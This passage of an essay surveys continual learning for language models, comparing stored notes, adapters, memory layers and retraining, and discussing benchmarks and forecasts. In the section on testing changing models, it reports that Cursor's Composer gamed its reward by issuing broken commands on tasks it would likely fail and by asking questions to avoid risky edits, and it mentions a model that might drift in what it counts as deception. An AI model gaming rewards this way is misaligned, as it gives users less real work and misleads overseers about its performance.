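Another commenter argued that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context window, but can't learn to play like the best humans from a similar amount of material. The post's writer answered that Claude can play a newly invented game to some extent, and that notes on its mistakes would help the next instance play better. Such notes probably would help, but improving on a beginner's play is far from mastery, and many people have read good chess advice without becoming strong players.

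An agent that can run code could instead write a chess program and save it. The post counts tools that a model builds for itself as part of that model's documentation. A skill stored as software is preserved in full and needs no space in the context window, but as with the cups puzzle, this works only where the rules are explicit.

### Which kinds of experience survive

Notes preserve facts and conventions well as long as someone keeps them current. *Magnolia* (2026) describes a chemistry agent whose notes record how a research project does its calculations. Without the notes, the agent missed conventions it could not have worked out from chemistry. It got these right when researchers pasted the facts into its prompt, so it had lacked information, not ability. The agent also copied an outdated setting from its notes. Once someone corrected the entry, it passed the task in full, with no change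 to the model. A factual error in a model's weights is much harder to find and correct.

Instructions and prohibitions can survive too, but only if the system stores them separately from its account of the work, as Wang and colleagues' remedy does. Reasons and doubts are more easily lost. *Wait...what was I doing?* points out that a summary rewords the agent's situation, which can make an open question look settled and change how cautious the agent is.

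Even a complete record sometimes lacks what the agent needs. Mishra and Mishra gave Claude Opus 4.8 full transcripts of earlier sessions, but it completed only 75% of the refunds whose amount had changed. It quoted the new amounts but declined to pay some of them without a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for them was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. This was arguably right. An employee who had handled the case might have remembered whether a supervisor had agreed, but the transcripts didn't include that information.

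Judgment that rests on many small distinctions, like that of Patel's editors, is the hardest to preserve. Instead of advice, an agent could store examples, such as a hundred old clips with their viewing figures, which keep details that nobody has put into words. But because the model's weights have not changed, it has to work out what the examples have in common again in every session. Only tests over a long series of related tasks can show whether it does this as well as a person who has learned from the same examples.

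## Updating the weights after deployment

A developer could train the model on those hundred clips once, so that it would not have to compare them again in every session. But this training would change weights that the model also uses for everything else it does.

### Why new training can damage old abilities

Suppose a tiny network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to output 2 for the input (1, 1), with both weights at 1. A developer then trains it to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that output, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now gives the right output for the new input, but it outputs 4 for the old one. Training on both examples together would have found weights of 3 and −1, which give the right output for both.

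Some new examples do no damage. If the new task had been to answer 4 to (1, −1), training would have raised w₁ to 3 and lowered w₂ to −1, and the old answer would still be 2. The damage depends on how much the inputs overlap, which is measured by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the results. The overlap with (1, 1) is 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, −1). In a large network, the damage depends on whether the old and new examples push the weights in overlapping directions.

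Researchers call a severe loss of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer. The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones. It works, but the developer has to keep the old material and pay to train on it again.

### Retraining on users' sessions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, already retrains a model on its users' work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how this works for Composer, the company's coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version and turns users' reactions into rewards. Training then adjusts all the weights, and Cursor releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. The cycle takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.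 For its earlier autocomplete model, Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

In a comparison between versions, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Jackson and colleagues do not give the model's size or measure forgetting, although the tests before each release should catch severe forgetting.

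This is close to the daily training that an *AI 2027* writer described in reply to Patel. But the rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch of sessions. Composer can therefore learn what programmers generally dislike, but one laboratory's way of preparing slides would be lost among billions of tokens from other people. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organizations.

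### Add-on weights made from a document

A developer can also leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It replaces a table of weights W with

W′ = W + αBA

where A and B are two much thinner tables and α is a scaling factor. If W has 2,000 rows and 9,000 columns, it contains 18 million numbers. With eight columns in B and eight rows in A, the addition has only 88,000, or about 0.5% as many.

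A developer can put a document into such an adapter by having the model answer questions with the document in its context window, then training the adapter until the model gives the same answers without the document. This is called context distillation, and it is slow. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to read a document and produce the adapter directly. On one set of long documents, ordinary distillation with 25 practice questions took almost eight minutes per document. The second network took about 0.2 seconds, and the model gave better answers with its adapters.

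Charakorn and colleagues tested this mainly on a model with 2 billion weights. With an adapter, the model achieved 91% of the score it got with the text in its window on the best of three tests with short passages, and 66% on the worst. On three sets of longer documents, it achieved between 48% and 86%. Reading the text was therefore still more accurate, but on long documents it took about 1 gigabyte of additional memory, compared with less than 0.1 gigabytes for an adapter.

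Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, so nothing is permanently forgotten. But while the adapter is in place, it can interfere with the model's other knowledge. When Charakorn and colleagues made an adapter from the sentence "You are a useful assistant" and asked the model unrelated questions, its score fell from 0.20 to 0.10. They suspect that the second network had learned to treat every question as being about the document, because all its training questions were.

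*Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter for a document it had not been trained on, the model correctly predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens, each from the tokens before it. This was about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. The test measures recall. The planned next step is to measure how much the adapters help with real tasks.

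Someone who works with many documents would soon have many adapters. Doc-to-LoRA joins the adapters for successive parts of a long text, so they take up more space as the text grows. *Latent Merger* (2026) presents a way to combine adapters from several documents into one of limited size, which, like summarizing notes, requires choosing what to leave out.

### Layers that learn while reading

Another group of methods updates part of the network as it processes a text. In Google's Titans design, a small memory network M runs alongside attention. From each token the model computes a key k and a value v, and M learns to return the value when given the key. A simplified version of the update is

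Mₜ = αMₜ₋₁ − η∇‖Mₜ₋₁(kₜ) − vₜ‖²

Mₜ stands for the memory network's weights after token t. The last term moves them in the direction that reduces the error, and η sets the step size. A surprising token produces a large error and so a large change. When α is slightly below 1, old contents gradually fade.

The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that the largest Titans model had 760 million weights. One version, trained on the task, answered more than 90% of questions correctly when the relevant facts were scattered over a million tokens. But a memory of fixed size loses detail. In a separate comparison, where models had to find one of several similar entries in a text of 16,000 tokens, Titans succeeded 8% of the time and an ordinary transformer 61%.

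*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a simpler method, which continues ordinary next-token training on the text the model is reading. Ordinary training does not prepare a model for this, so during training the researchers treat each text as if it were new, update the model on it, and adjust the starting weights so that such updates help. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) uses the same learning signal but notes that full updates through every adapted layer would take a lot of computation at test time.

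These methods were designed for long texts, and the tests measure memory within a single text. The learning would outlast a session only if software saved the changed weights and loaded them for the next one.

### Nested Learning and sleep

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) point out that a transformer's memory has only two speeds. Attention takes in each new token immediately but keeps nothing after the session, while the other weights never change. Their design, Hope, adds speeds in between by replacing a fixed block of weights with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. If one block updates every 1,000 tokens and the next every 10,000, a 100,000-token text updates the first block 100 times and the second 10 times. The slower block may still hold information that the faster one has lost.

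To test this, they converted Llama models with 3 and 8 billion weights and trained them on a further 15 billion tokens. In one kind of test, the models learned to sort customer questions or encyclopedia entries into categories as new categories were added. Hope did better than several established methods, including one that protects the weights most important to earlier tasks.

A more demanding test used Manchu and Kalamang, which the models had not learned in training. The models received material on one language and then the other, and had to translate both into English. An ordinary model did well when it was given each language separately but lost most of that gain when it was given them in sequence. With three additional memory levels, Hope almost matched the ordinary model's results on the separate languages.

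In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) added a phase in which the model takes in nothing new. Before a fast block updates, the software saves a copy of the model as a teacher. It adds a small set of new weights to the next slower block and trains only those, until the updated model behaves like the teacher. The fast block can then change without the model losing the old knowledge. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice material, and training rewards it for material that improves its performance.

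In one experiment, a model had to absorb 200 encyclopedia passages and answer 974 questions without seeing them again.

| Method | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% |
| Training directly on the passages | 32.0% |
| SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training material | 43.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 36.2% |
| Full sleep method | 46.2% |

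Training directly on the text barely helped, which helps explain why developers prefer to put documents in the context window. The full method added about 140 correct answers, but the model still got more than half the questions wrong.

The sleep method also raised an 8-billion-weight model's score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 73.8% to 79.2%. In the test with two languages, ordinary further training did worse on at least one language than leaving the weights alone, so forgetting is still a problem at this size.

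| Method | What changes | How often | Largest model tested | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer's retraining | All weights | Up to every five hours | Size not given | No figure, but tests precede each release |
| Doc-to-LoRA | An added adapter | Once per document | 7 billion weights | Nothing permanent, but unrelated answers got 28% to 52% worse with the adapter in place |
| Titans | A small memory network | While reading | 760 million | Much of the detail in long texts |
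| Hope | Blocks of weights | At several fixed intervals | 8 billion | Little of two languages learned in sequence |
| Sleep | Fast blocks, plus new weights in slower ones | Before each scheduled update | 8 billion | Little of two languages learned in sequence |

Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less." He said people still had to supply neatly packaged data, whereas a human-level learner would have to find its own examples and work out what problem it was solving. Ali Behrouz also said he doubted that the work was enough for continual learning.

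The tests with categories are the weakest part of the evidence. *Continual Learning Should Move Beyond Incremental Classification* (2025) argues that researchers rely too much on such tests, and that methods that succeed at them may not generalize as well as people assume. Learning two languages is closer to what a new employee does, but still very different from working in an office for six months.

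### Whether forgetting is the main problem

Sutton and Javed think the world is too complex for any agent to stop updating what it knows, a view they call the big world hypothesis. They also think the world is too complex for any simulator, and consider synthetic training data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital. Sutton objects even to the phrase "continual learning", because he thinks all learning is continual. He thinks language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed want to build a mind with a trillion weights that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts.

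The hypothesis is a good reason to expect any fixed body of knowledge to become outdated. But it does not show that the updates have to go into the weights, since an agent that corrects its notes is also updating what it knows. The hypothesis also implies that a network of fixed size has to forget some old knowledge to make room for new, because it cannot hold everything in a much larger world.

Sutton nevertheless calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm he helped develop. The algorithm repeatedly resets a few little-used units in a network to fresh starting values. It was meant mainly to prevent loss of plasticity, a different problem in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. Resetting units frees them to learn, but does not by itself protect what the other units have stored.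 Sutton's claim needs a demonstration on a large language model.

The AI researcher Andrew Lampinen also thinks that forgetting can be overcome, but for a different reason. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay from May 2026, he argues that researchers focused on the wrong problems because they studied small networks, sometimes with only a few layers. Larger networks forget less, partly because different tasks push their weights in directions that overlap less, as in the harmless example above. Training on a broad range of material first also reduces forgetting. Developers already train language models in several very different stages, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

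Lampinen adds that knowledge that seems lost is often still in the network. Several studies found most of the damage in the last layers, and retraining these restored earlier abilities fairly easily. Transformer, by contrast, mentions some evidence that larger language models forget more. These findings may not conflict, because a model that starts with more abilities also has more to lose.

Lampinen thinks the real gap is in cumulative learning. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and the new concept may improve her understanding of the earlier ones. Language models have learned far more concepts than she has, yet they do not learn an entirely new field as efficiently or reliably as one might expect. They often learn a task from their context window, but nobody has a general method for carrying what they learn there into later work.

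Lampinen suggests that developers might combine existing methods, so that a model writes notes, retrieves them and later trains on them. Or they might have to remove the sharp boundary between what a model learns from its context and what it learns in training. The brain has no such boundary, since its connections change on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

Most of the experiments with Hope and sleep measure what a model retains. Only a few results, such as the gain in mathematics, are relevant to whether learning one thing makes the next easier, and none of them comes from a long series of tasks.

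### Separate weights for each user

Serving every customer with the same weights saves a lot of storage and memory reads, and a company loses that saving if it lets each customer's model learn separately. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and takes up one terabyte. The hardware has to read the weights from memory to produce each token, but it can use one read for many customers at once. If 100 customers each had their own version, the company would need 100 terabytes of storage and 100 separate reads.

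Adapters greatly reduce the storage needed. If each were 0.5% of the size of a one-terabyte model, 100 of them would add half a terabyte, and the customers could still share the original weights. Hope is harder to serve this way because almost all its weights can change during a session.

The overhang essay therefore predicts that the first uses will be updates shared by many people, or custom models for companies. A model trained on a company's code, documents and internal messages might hold more information about the company than any single employee does. If it could do some of the work of an engineer paid $200,000 a year, storing a separate set of weights would be cheap by comparison.

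### Testing a model that keeps changing

When developers test a model before release, they assume that users will get the same model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that if models keep learning, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore." Users might also teach a model something harmful on purpose. The overhang essay describes a subtler risk, in which a model that refuses to deceive people gradually changes what it counts as deception.

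Cursor's Composer model shows how learning from users can go wrong by accident. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model had issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation. That is true when the trick annoys users, but a model could also learn to please them in ways that do harm later.

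Frequent releases leave more room for mistakes to get through. A new version every five hours makes about 1,750 a year. If each had a 0.1% chance of containing a serious fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one in a year would be

1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 83%

Cursor can run the same tests on each version of its model and withdraw a bad one. But if a million customers each had a model that updated every week, there would be 52 million versions a year, and people could examine almost none of them. Keeping the original weights frozen and putting everything new into removable adapters would make it easier to undo a mistake, but someone would still have to notice it first.

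### What the laboratories have said and shipped

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further than Amodei and predicted that researchers would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was "three or four or five" big papers away. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, mentioned that future Gemini models could include Titans.

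By late 2026, Cursor was training on users' sessions, and OpenAI and Anthropic had added note-based memory to their chat products. Google had published its sleep method, but Google Research's October 27 announcement, *The sleep framework*, still described deployed language models as "largely static." With a few weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction does not seem to have come true, unless frequent retraining or good notes count as a satisfying solution.

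The overhang essay, from early 2026, argues that progress could be sudden. An overhang is unused potential that one missing part would release. Here the missing part is a way to move what a model learns in its context window into its weights. If researchers found one, and no other major obstacle appeared, models could build up skills over weeks of work. The essay compares this to the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, after which the length of tasks models could complete began to grow faster.

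One commenter objected that the missing part might be data. Books and web pages rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so a model trained on them has few examples of learning that it could imitate. If so, a better design would not add much capability until someone collected such records, and progress would be more gradual. The size of the overhang also depends on how much experience current agents lose when they rely on notes. If an agent's notes already preserve most of what matters, it would gain little from a new way to store it.

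### What success would prove

The answer depends on which method succeeds. Context distillation trains a model to answer as it would with the document in its window, so the model learns to reproduce what it already understands by reading. If Byrnes is right that a frozen model cannot grasp linear algebra from a textbook, an adapter trained to imitate that model reading the textbook would reproduce that failure. A perfect Doc-to-LoRA would save space and time, but it would not show that models had lacked a deeper ability to learn.

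Learning from results could show more, because rewards can favor answers better than any the model would have given after reading. If a model trained on six months of its own office work did much better than a copy given excellent notes on the same six months, Patel would be right that something important does not survive in text. If the trained model only matched the copy at a tenth of the cost, lasting memory would save money without making the model more capable.

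Patel could be right about the need for memory but wrong about how hard it is to add. If adapters and frequent retraining are enough, language models will have needed only a modest addition, and AGI may be closer than Patel thought. If memory instead requires a network that learns from the start, as Sutton and Javed propose, today's models will look less like a step toward AGI.

Lampinen cautions that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal, since a model can reach new results in a field even if a mathematician would learn that field more efficiently. Solving continual learning would therefore not show that general intelligence requires it if agents with fixed weights and good notes were already doing the same jobs.

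## Tests and forecasts that would separate the two positions

Experiments could show whether agents with fixed weights and good notes can do the same jobs as people, but most benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) don't test this. The model is scored on each task separately and keeps no memory of earlier ones. Those memories would help little anyway, because each task comes with all the information it requires. A high score therefore shows how well a model performs when it is new to a job.

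Giving a model a series of tasks doesn't test learning if the tasks are unrelated. *Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition in which answering the fourth question does not help with the fifth. A test of learning needs tasks that share something an agent can discover only by working on them, such as the odd naming rules of one company's database. It also needs feedback, and the tasks must be hard enough that a stronger model couldn't solve them without that experience.

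### Measuring gain

Researchers can separate learning from ability by running the same system twice on the same sequence of tasks. In one run the system keeps its memory, and in the other the software wipes it before every task. The gain on task t is

gₜ = rₜ(memory kept) − rₜ(memory wiped)

where r is the score. Anything that makes the task easy or hard affects both scores, so the difference shows what the experience was worth.

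In one test, an agent answers questions about an unfamiliar database and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Its score on a question is the share of the 15 queries it leaves unused. Suppose that on the twentieth question it uses 9 queries with its memory wiped and 3 with its memory kept. The scores are 0.4 and 0.8, so the gain is 0.4. If the maximum score is 1, the agent could have gained at most 0.6, so its normalized gain is 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%.

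A system with a large gain can still be worse at the job than one with no gain. An employer would prefer a system that scores 0.9 on every task to one that climbs from 0.2 to 0.6. A positive gain for a model with fixed weights shows that text can carry some learning from one task to the next, but it doesn't show whether a person would have learned more.

### What Continual Learning Bench found

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured gain on 301 problems in six areas. Agents fixed issues in one codebase, queried a database, forecast furniture sales, estimated survival in clinical studies, mapped occupied radio channels and played poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. Experts in each area checked that knowledge from earlier problems would help with later ones. Some tasks also changed as the agent worked. Halfway through the database task, for example,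 a migration renamed tables and changed data formats, so part of what the agent had learned was no longer true.

| How the system remembers | Model | Normalized gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole history in its context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, which summarizes long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0, which extracts facts and retrieves them | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
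| Keeps the whole history in its context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. The full history did beat the playbook, and it beat the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, though, the notepad gained more than the full history (9.4% against 6.2%). Mem0 matched the full history's gain with GPT-5.4, and the margins of error for the top few systems overlap. The best system gained mostly on sales forecasting, radio channels and the database, and learned almost nothing about the codebase, the poker opponent or the clinical studies.

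In some failures, the model still had the relevant information but used it badly. Asawa describes an agent that lowered a sales forecast after taking its feedback to mean that the forecast was too high. It then decided that the lower forecast was too low and went back to the original, although the two results together suggested that the right number was in between. Another agent had useful definitions in its notepad but dismissed them as belonging to a different study.

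In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed the same twelve systems, none of which used a model newer than Claude Opus 4.7. None of the systems updates its weights, so the results cannot show whether weight updates would help more than notes. Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some of the tasks. Until those scores exist, nobody can say whether capturing a quarter of the possible gain is poor, because people might capture 30% or 90%.

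*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) covers more kinds of work and newer models. It has 120 series of five assignments from 89 professional roles, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.67% of the assignments. The paper mainly compares agents that submit once with agents that get feedback after a failure and may try again. The second attempt raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points, but this gain combines the effect of feedback with the effect of another try.

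### Why studies of memory disagree

The choice of tasks can decide whether memory appears to help. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much experience improved later results in two kinds of task sequence. One kind was built so that solutions, evidence or working methods from earlier tasks were useful in later ones. The other kind was ordinary sequences, without that guarantee. The tasks included coding, research and language reasoning, and none of the memory designs changed the model's weights.

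On the ordinary sequences, the tests barely distinguished good memory designs from bad ones. The gains from memory were often small, and memory sometimes made agents perform worse. The designed sequences showed much more clearly which memories absorbed new knowledge well. So if a study finds no benefit from memory, its tasks may have given the agents nothing useful to remember.

In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) used two existing benchmarks and had agents work through up to 20 personal-assistant tasks or 40 software issues in a single session. Compared with separate runs of the same tasks, the average score changed by at most 1.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and fell by 5.9 points for DeepSeek v4 Pro.

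With memory, the agents produced 20% to 60% fewer output tokens and, on the software issues, opened 24% to 32% fewer files, because their memory already held information about the code. Total cost fell by less, because the model also had to process a longer history for each task. Employees get faster with experience in a similar way, so a test that counts only correct answers can miss part of the benefit of experience.

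The agents also carried mistakes into later tasks. One wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it without checking whether there were more. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had everything. Froger and colleagues did not assign the scripts at random, so harder tasks may explain some of the difference.

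Agents did worse with a larger context window. When they could keep up to 900,000 tokens of history instead of summarizing it near 200,000, they scored 4 to 15 points lower on the software issues than in separate runs. Keeping the whole history had worked best on Continual Learning Bench, but that benchmark was designed so that earlier problems mattered to later ones.

Agents seem to do worse in long sessions partly because developers usually train them on one task at a time, so they rarely see a long history of other work. Froger and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion weights in sessions that continued from about 100,000 tokens of earlier tasks. On software issues, which this training had not included, the model scored 6.0 points lower in one long session than with no history. The drop was 21.9 points for a copy trained on the same data one task at a time. Developers can thus train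 a model to use its history better before release.

How an agent organizes its memory also affects its performance. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent repaired code over 12 rounds. Compared with never updating its memory, it scored 0.055 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it sorted what it had learned by type of task, and 0.008 lower when it used one shared memory. The results in *SCLATE* (2026) were more favorable to memory. Over 346 rounds with ten models, every kind of memory beat having none, but no single kind was best for every model.

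### Code that agents have to extend

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents cope with the later effects of their own shortcuts in code. In each of its 36 problems, an agent writes a program and then extends it as new requirements arrive, with 196 stages in total. In one problem, a code-search tool first handles only Python, then also JavaScript and C++, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds the rules of Python into every part of the tool at the start has to rewrite much of it later.

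In *SlopCode Bench*, the agent keeps its files between stages but not its conversation, so its code is nearly all the memory it has. None of the 15 agents in the original study passed every stage of any problem. The best one, running on GPT-5.5, passed all the tests, including those from earlier stages, in 14.8% of the stages. By late November, GPT-6 Astra had raised this only to 16.3%, according to Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

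Astra passed every test, including those for features from earlier stages, in 32 of the 196 stages. It passed every test of the new features in 62 stages, but in 30 of those something from an earlier stage was still broken or had broken again. This scoring is strict, because a fault that the agent never finds counts against every later stage.

The code also got worse as it grew. In 77% of runs, complexity became more concentrated in functions that were already complicated, and in 75.5% the share of redundant code rose. Orlanski and colleagues found that 473 human-written Python projects deteriorated less often and by less over their histories. Telling agents to write clean code improved their initial code but did not slow the decline.

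This looks like another form of Patel's complaint, since the agents do not become better programmers by working with the results of their earlier decisions. But the study included no runs where agents kept their conversation or a file explaining their design, so it cannot show how much memory would have helped. The human projects were also different programs, written over longer periods. Poor planning in the first stage could produce the same decline even in an agent with perfect recall.

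### Time horizons and the newcomer's job

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (T/h)ᵇ)

where T is the time the expert needs, b sets how steeply success falls, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of 12 hours and b = 1, a model would complete 80% of 3-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

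*AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) gives horizons of 2 seconds for GPT-2, about 2 hours for OpenAI's o3 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would grow from 12 hours to a working month of 167 hours in a little over two years. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, it doubled faster, about every four months.

Developers have released several stronger models since Opus 4.6, but long horizons are becoming hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says that even the updated set has relatively few tasks that challenge the latest models, so a figure of 12 hours or more depends on a small number of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that new models may go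 unmeasured for some time, or permanently.

Better measurements would not remove Herd's objection that the tasks may have been selected, in effect, for needing little memory. The people whose times set the standard were mostly contractors, who, like the model, had to start from a written description. METR is therefore comparing the model with people who are also new to the work. Suppose a change to a codebase takes a contractor eight hours but takes an employee who knows the code two. A model that succeeds at such changes half the time has a horizon of eight hours, but each success saves the company only two hours of its employee's work.

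If Herd is right, time horizons could keep growing until models can complete month-long projects from a written brief, while most jobs are still done better by someone who has been there for a month. METR could test this by timing experienced employees as well as contractors on the same tasks. The larger the difference between their times on a task, the more the task depends on memory.

### A more decisive experiment

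A clearer test would take fifty related tasks from one real workplace, in the order they arose, and give them to three agents running on the same model. One agent would keep its files and notes between tasks. The other two would lose theirs after each task, but one of them would get a larger budget, so that it costs as much to run as the agent with memory. Several people new to the workplace would do the same tasks, because the part of Patel's argument that still stands is that models fall behind people.

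The larger budget matters because memory adds to the cost of each task. Suppose the wiped agent costs $2 per task, and writing and rereading notes raises the cost to $3 for the agent with memory. The other wiped agent then has an extra dollar per task for longer reasoning or more attempts. If it does as well as the agent with memory, the notes helped no more than the extra reasoning or attempts did.

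The tasks would have to depend on facts that nobody has written down, such as which customers expect a phone call. Some facts should change partway through, as the right tool changed in Zhou and colleagues' test. Some tasks should require judgments that are hard to put into words, like telling macrophages from lookalikes. The graders should not know whose work they are reading.

The table shows four possible results, as invented success rates on the last ten tasks.

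| Memory kept | Memory wiped | Wiped, with a larger budget | People | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 40% | 50% | 78% | Notes carry nearly everything that matters |
| 50% | 40% | 48% | 80% | People learn something that the notes do not carry |
| 74% | 40% | 73% | 76% | More reasoning can replace memory |
| 60% | 58% | 61% | 62% | The tasks did not depend on experience |

One run of the sequence would not be enough. Running each agent through it 20 times would give 200 results per agent from the last ten tasks. If those results were independent, a difference between 75% and 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 points either way. They would not be fully independent, because one bad note can spoil many later tasks, so the true margin would be wider. Researchers would also need several workplaces to learn anything about work in general.

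At these prices, the 20 runs would cost about $8,000 for all three agents. The human comparison would cost far more, because ten people would need 250 working days if each task took half a day. That may be one reason human scores are often missing from such tests.

Parts of the experiment already exist. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), agents do five sequences of 100 tasks, both in order and independently, and can save skills as they go. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) measures how earlier work affects later machine-learning research when each task has a fixed budget. This second test is especially relevant to whether AI can speed up its own development without lasting memory.

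### What each side should expect

If Patel is right, the people will keep improving after the agent with memory has levelled off. The gap should be small in the first ten tasks and grow from then on, especially on work that is hard to describe. It would count against Patel's position if the agent kept pace with the people through all fifty tasks, including those that rest on unwritten judgment. Patel could reply that fifty tasks are too few to match six months in a job, so both sides should agree on the number beforehand.

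Lambert and others who think that records can replace learning inside the model should expect the agent with memory to keep up with the people and clearly beat both wiped agents. A result like the one in the table's second row would count against their view. They could reply that the agent's notes were poorly written. To check this, an experienced employee could write notes for another copy of the agent. If that copy also levelled off early, poor notes would not explain the result.

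People who think long reasoning or many parallel agents are enough without memory make the bolder prediction that the wiped agent with the larger budget will do about as well as the agent with memory. This is plausible for a theorem, since a new agent can rederive what an earlier one knew, but implausible when the task depends on a customer's unwritten preferences, because no amount of reasoning can recover them from a task description that omits them.

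All three agents have fixed weights, so a poor result would not prove that changing the weights would help. Testing that would require another copy trained on the first forty tasks. The fifty office tasks would also be weak evidence about whether a model can master a new science from text. Removing linear algebra from the training data, as Byrnes proposes, would test this better.

### What the forecasting record shows

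In his 2025 essay, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do in any white-collar work. In December 2025 he thought this might take another five to ten years, a range that includes 2032. The forecast is directly about memory and is still unresolved. However, it doesn't specify how the AI must learn, so a system with excellent notes could fulfill it without any change to its weights.

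Forecasts about mathematics have been inaccurate. A copy of Metaculus' *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* page from about a year before the proof showed a forecast of December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. That was 33 years too late, though only 21 people had contributed to the question. A larger group of 61 expected the next Millennium Prize Problem to be solved in September 2031, about five years after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof.

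Forecasters had become more optimistic by mid-2026, but not optimistic enough. Coinrithm, a site that lists prediction markets, showed a 41.9% chance on Manifold Markets that an AI would resolve the Riemann hypothesis before 2035. Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude about five months later.

These missed forecasts were about capability, not whether a system would learn from experience, and Claude's weights were fixed. They are evidence against the view that stateless models would fail at hard mathematics, but Patel's main examples were editing and office work.

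Forecasts of benchmark scores have a mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the results. The forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. Forecasters underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, by 20 points.

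Forecasters underestimated AI in several of these cases, which is a reason to move Patel's forecast a little earlier than 2032. But much of the progress came from training on tasks that a computer can check quickly, and a computer can't quickly check whether a model improves over months in a job. Douglas's prediction about continual learning, which did concern memory, seems to have overestimated progress.

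State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) makes a forecast much closer to the dispute. It predicts that after a month of working for customers, an agent still running on the same model will fail half as often as before on tasks it has not seen. If its failure rate fell from 30% to 15%, that would be the kind of improvement Patel could not get. But customers also learn to write better requests in a month, and they may stop asking for what the agent does badly. A fresh copy of the agent should therefore get the same tasks at the end of the month. If the copy failed 25% of the time, only 10 of the 15 percentage points would be due to the agent's experience.

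### How new evidence should change a forecast

Evidence should change a forecast only if one position makes it more likely than the other does. In symbols,

new odds = old odds × P(result | notes are enough) / P(result | notes are not enough)

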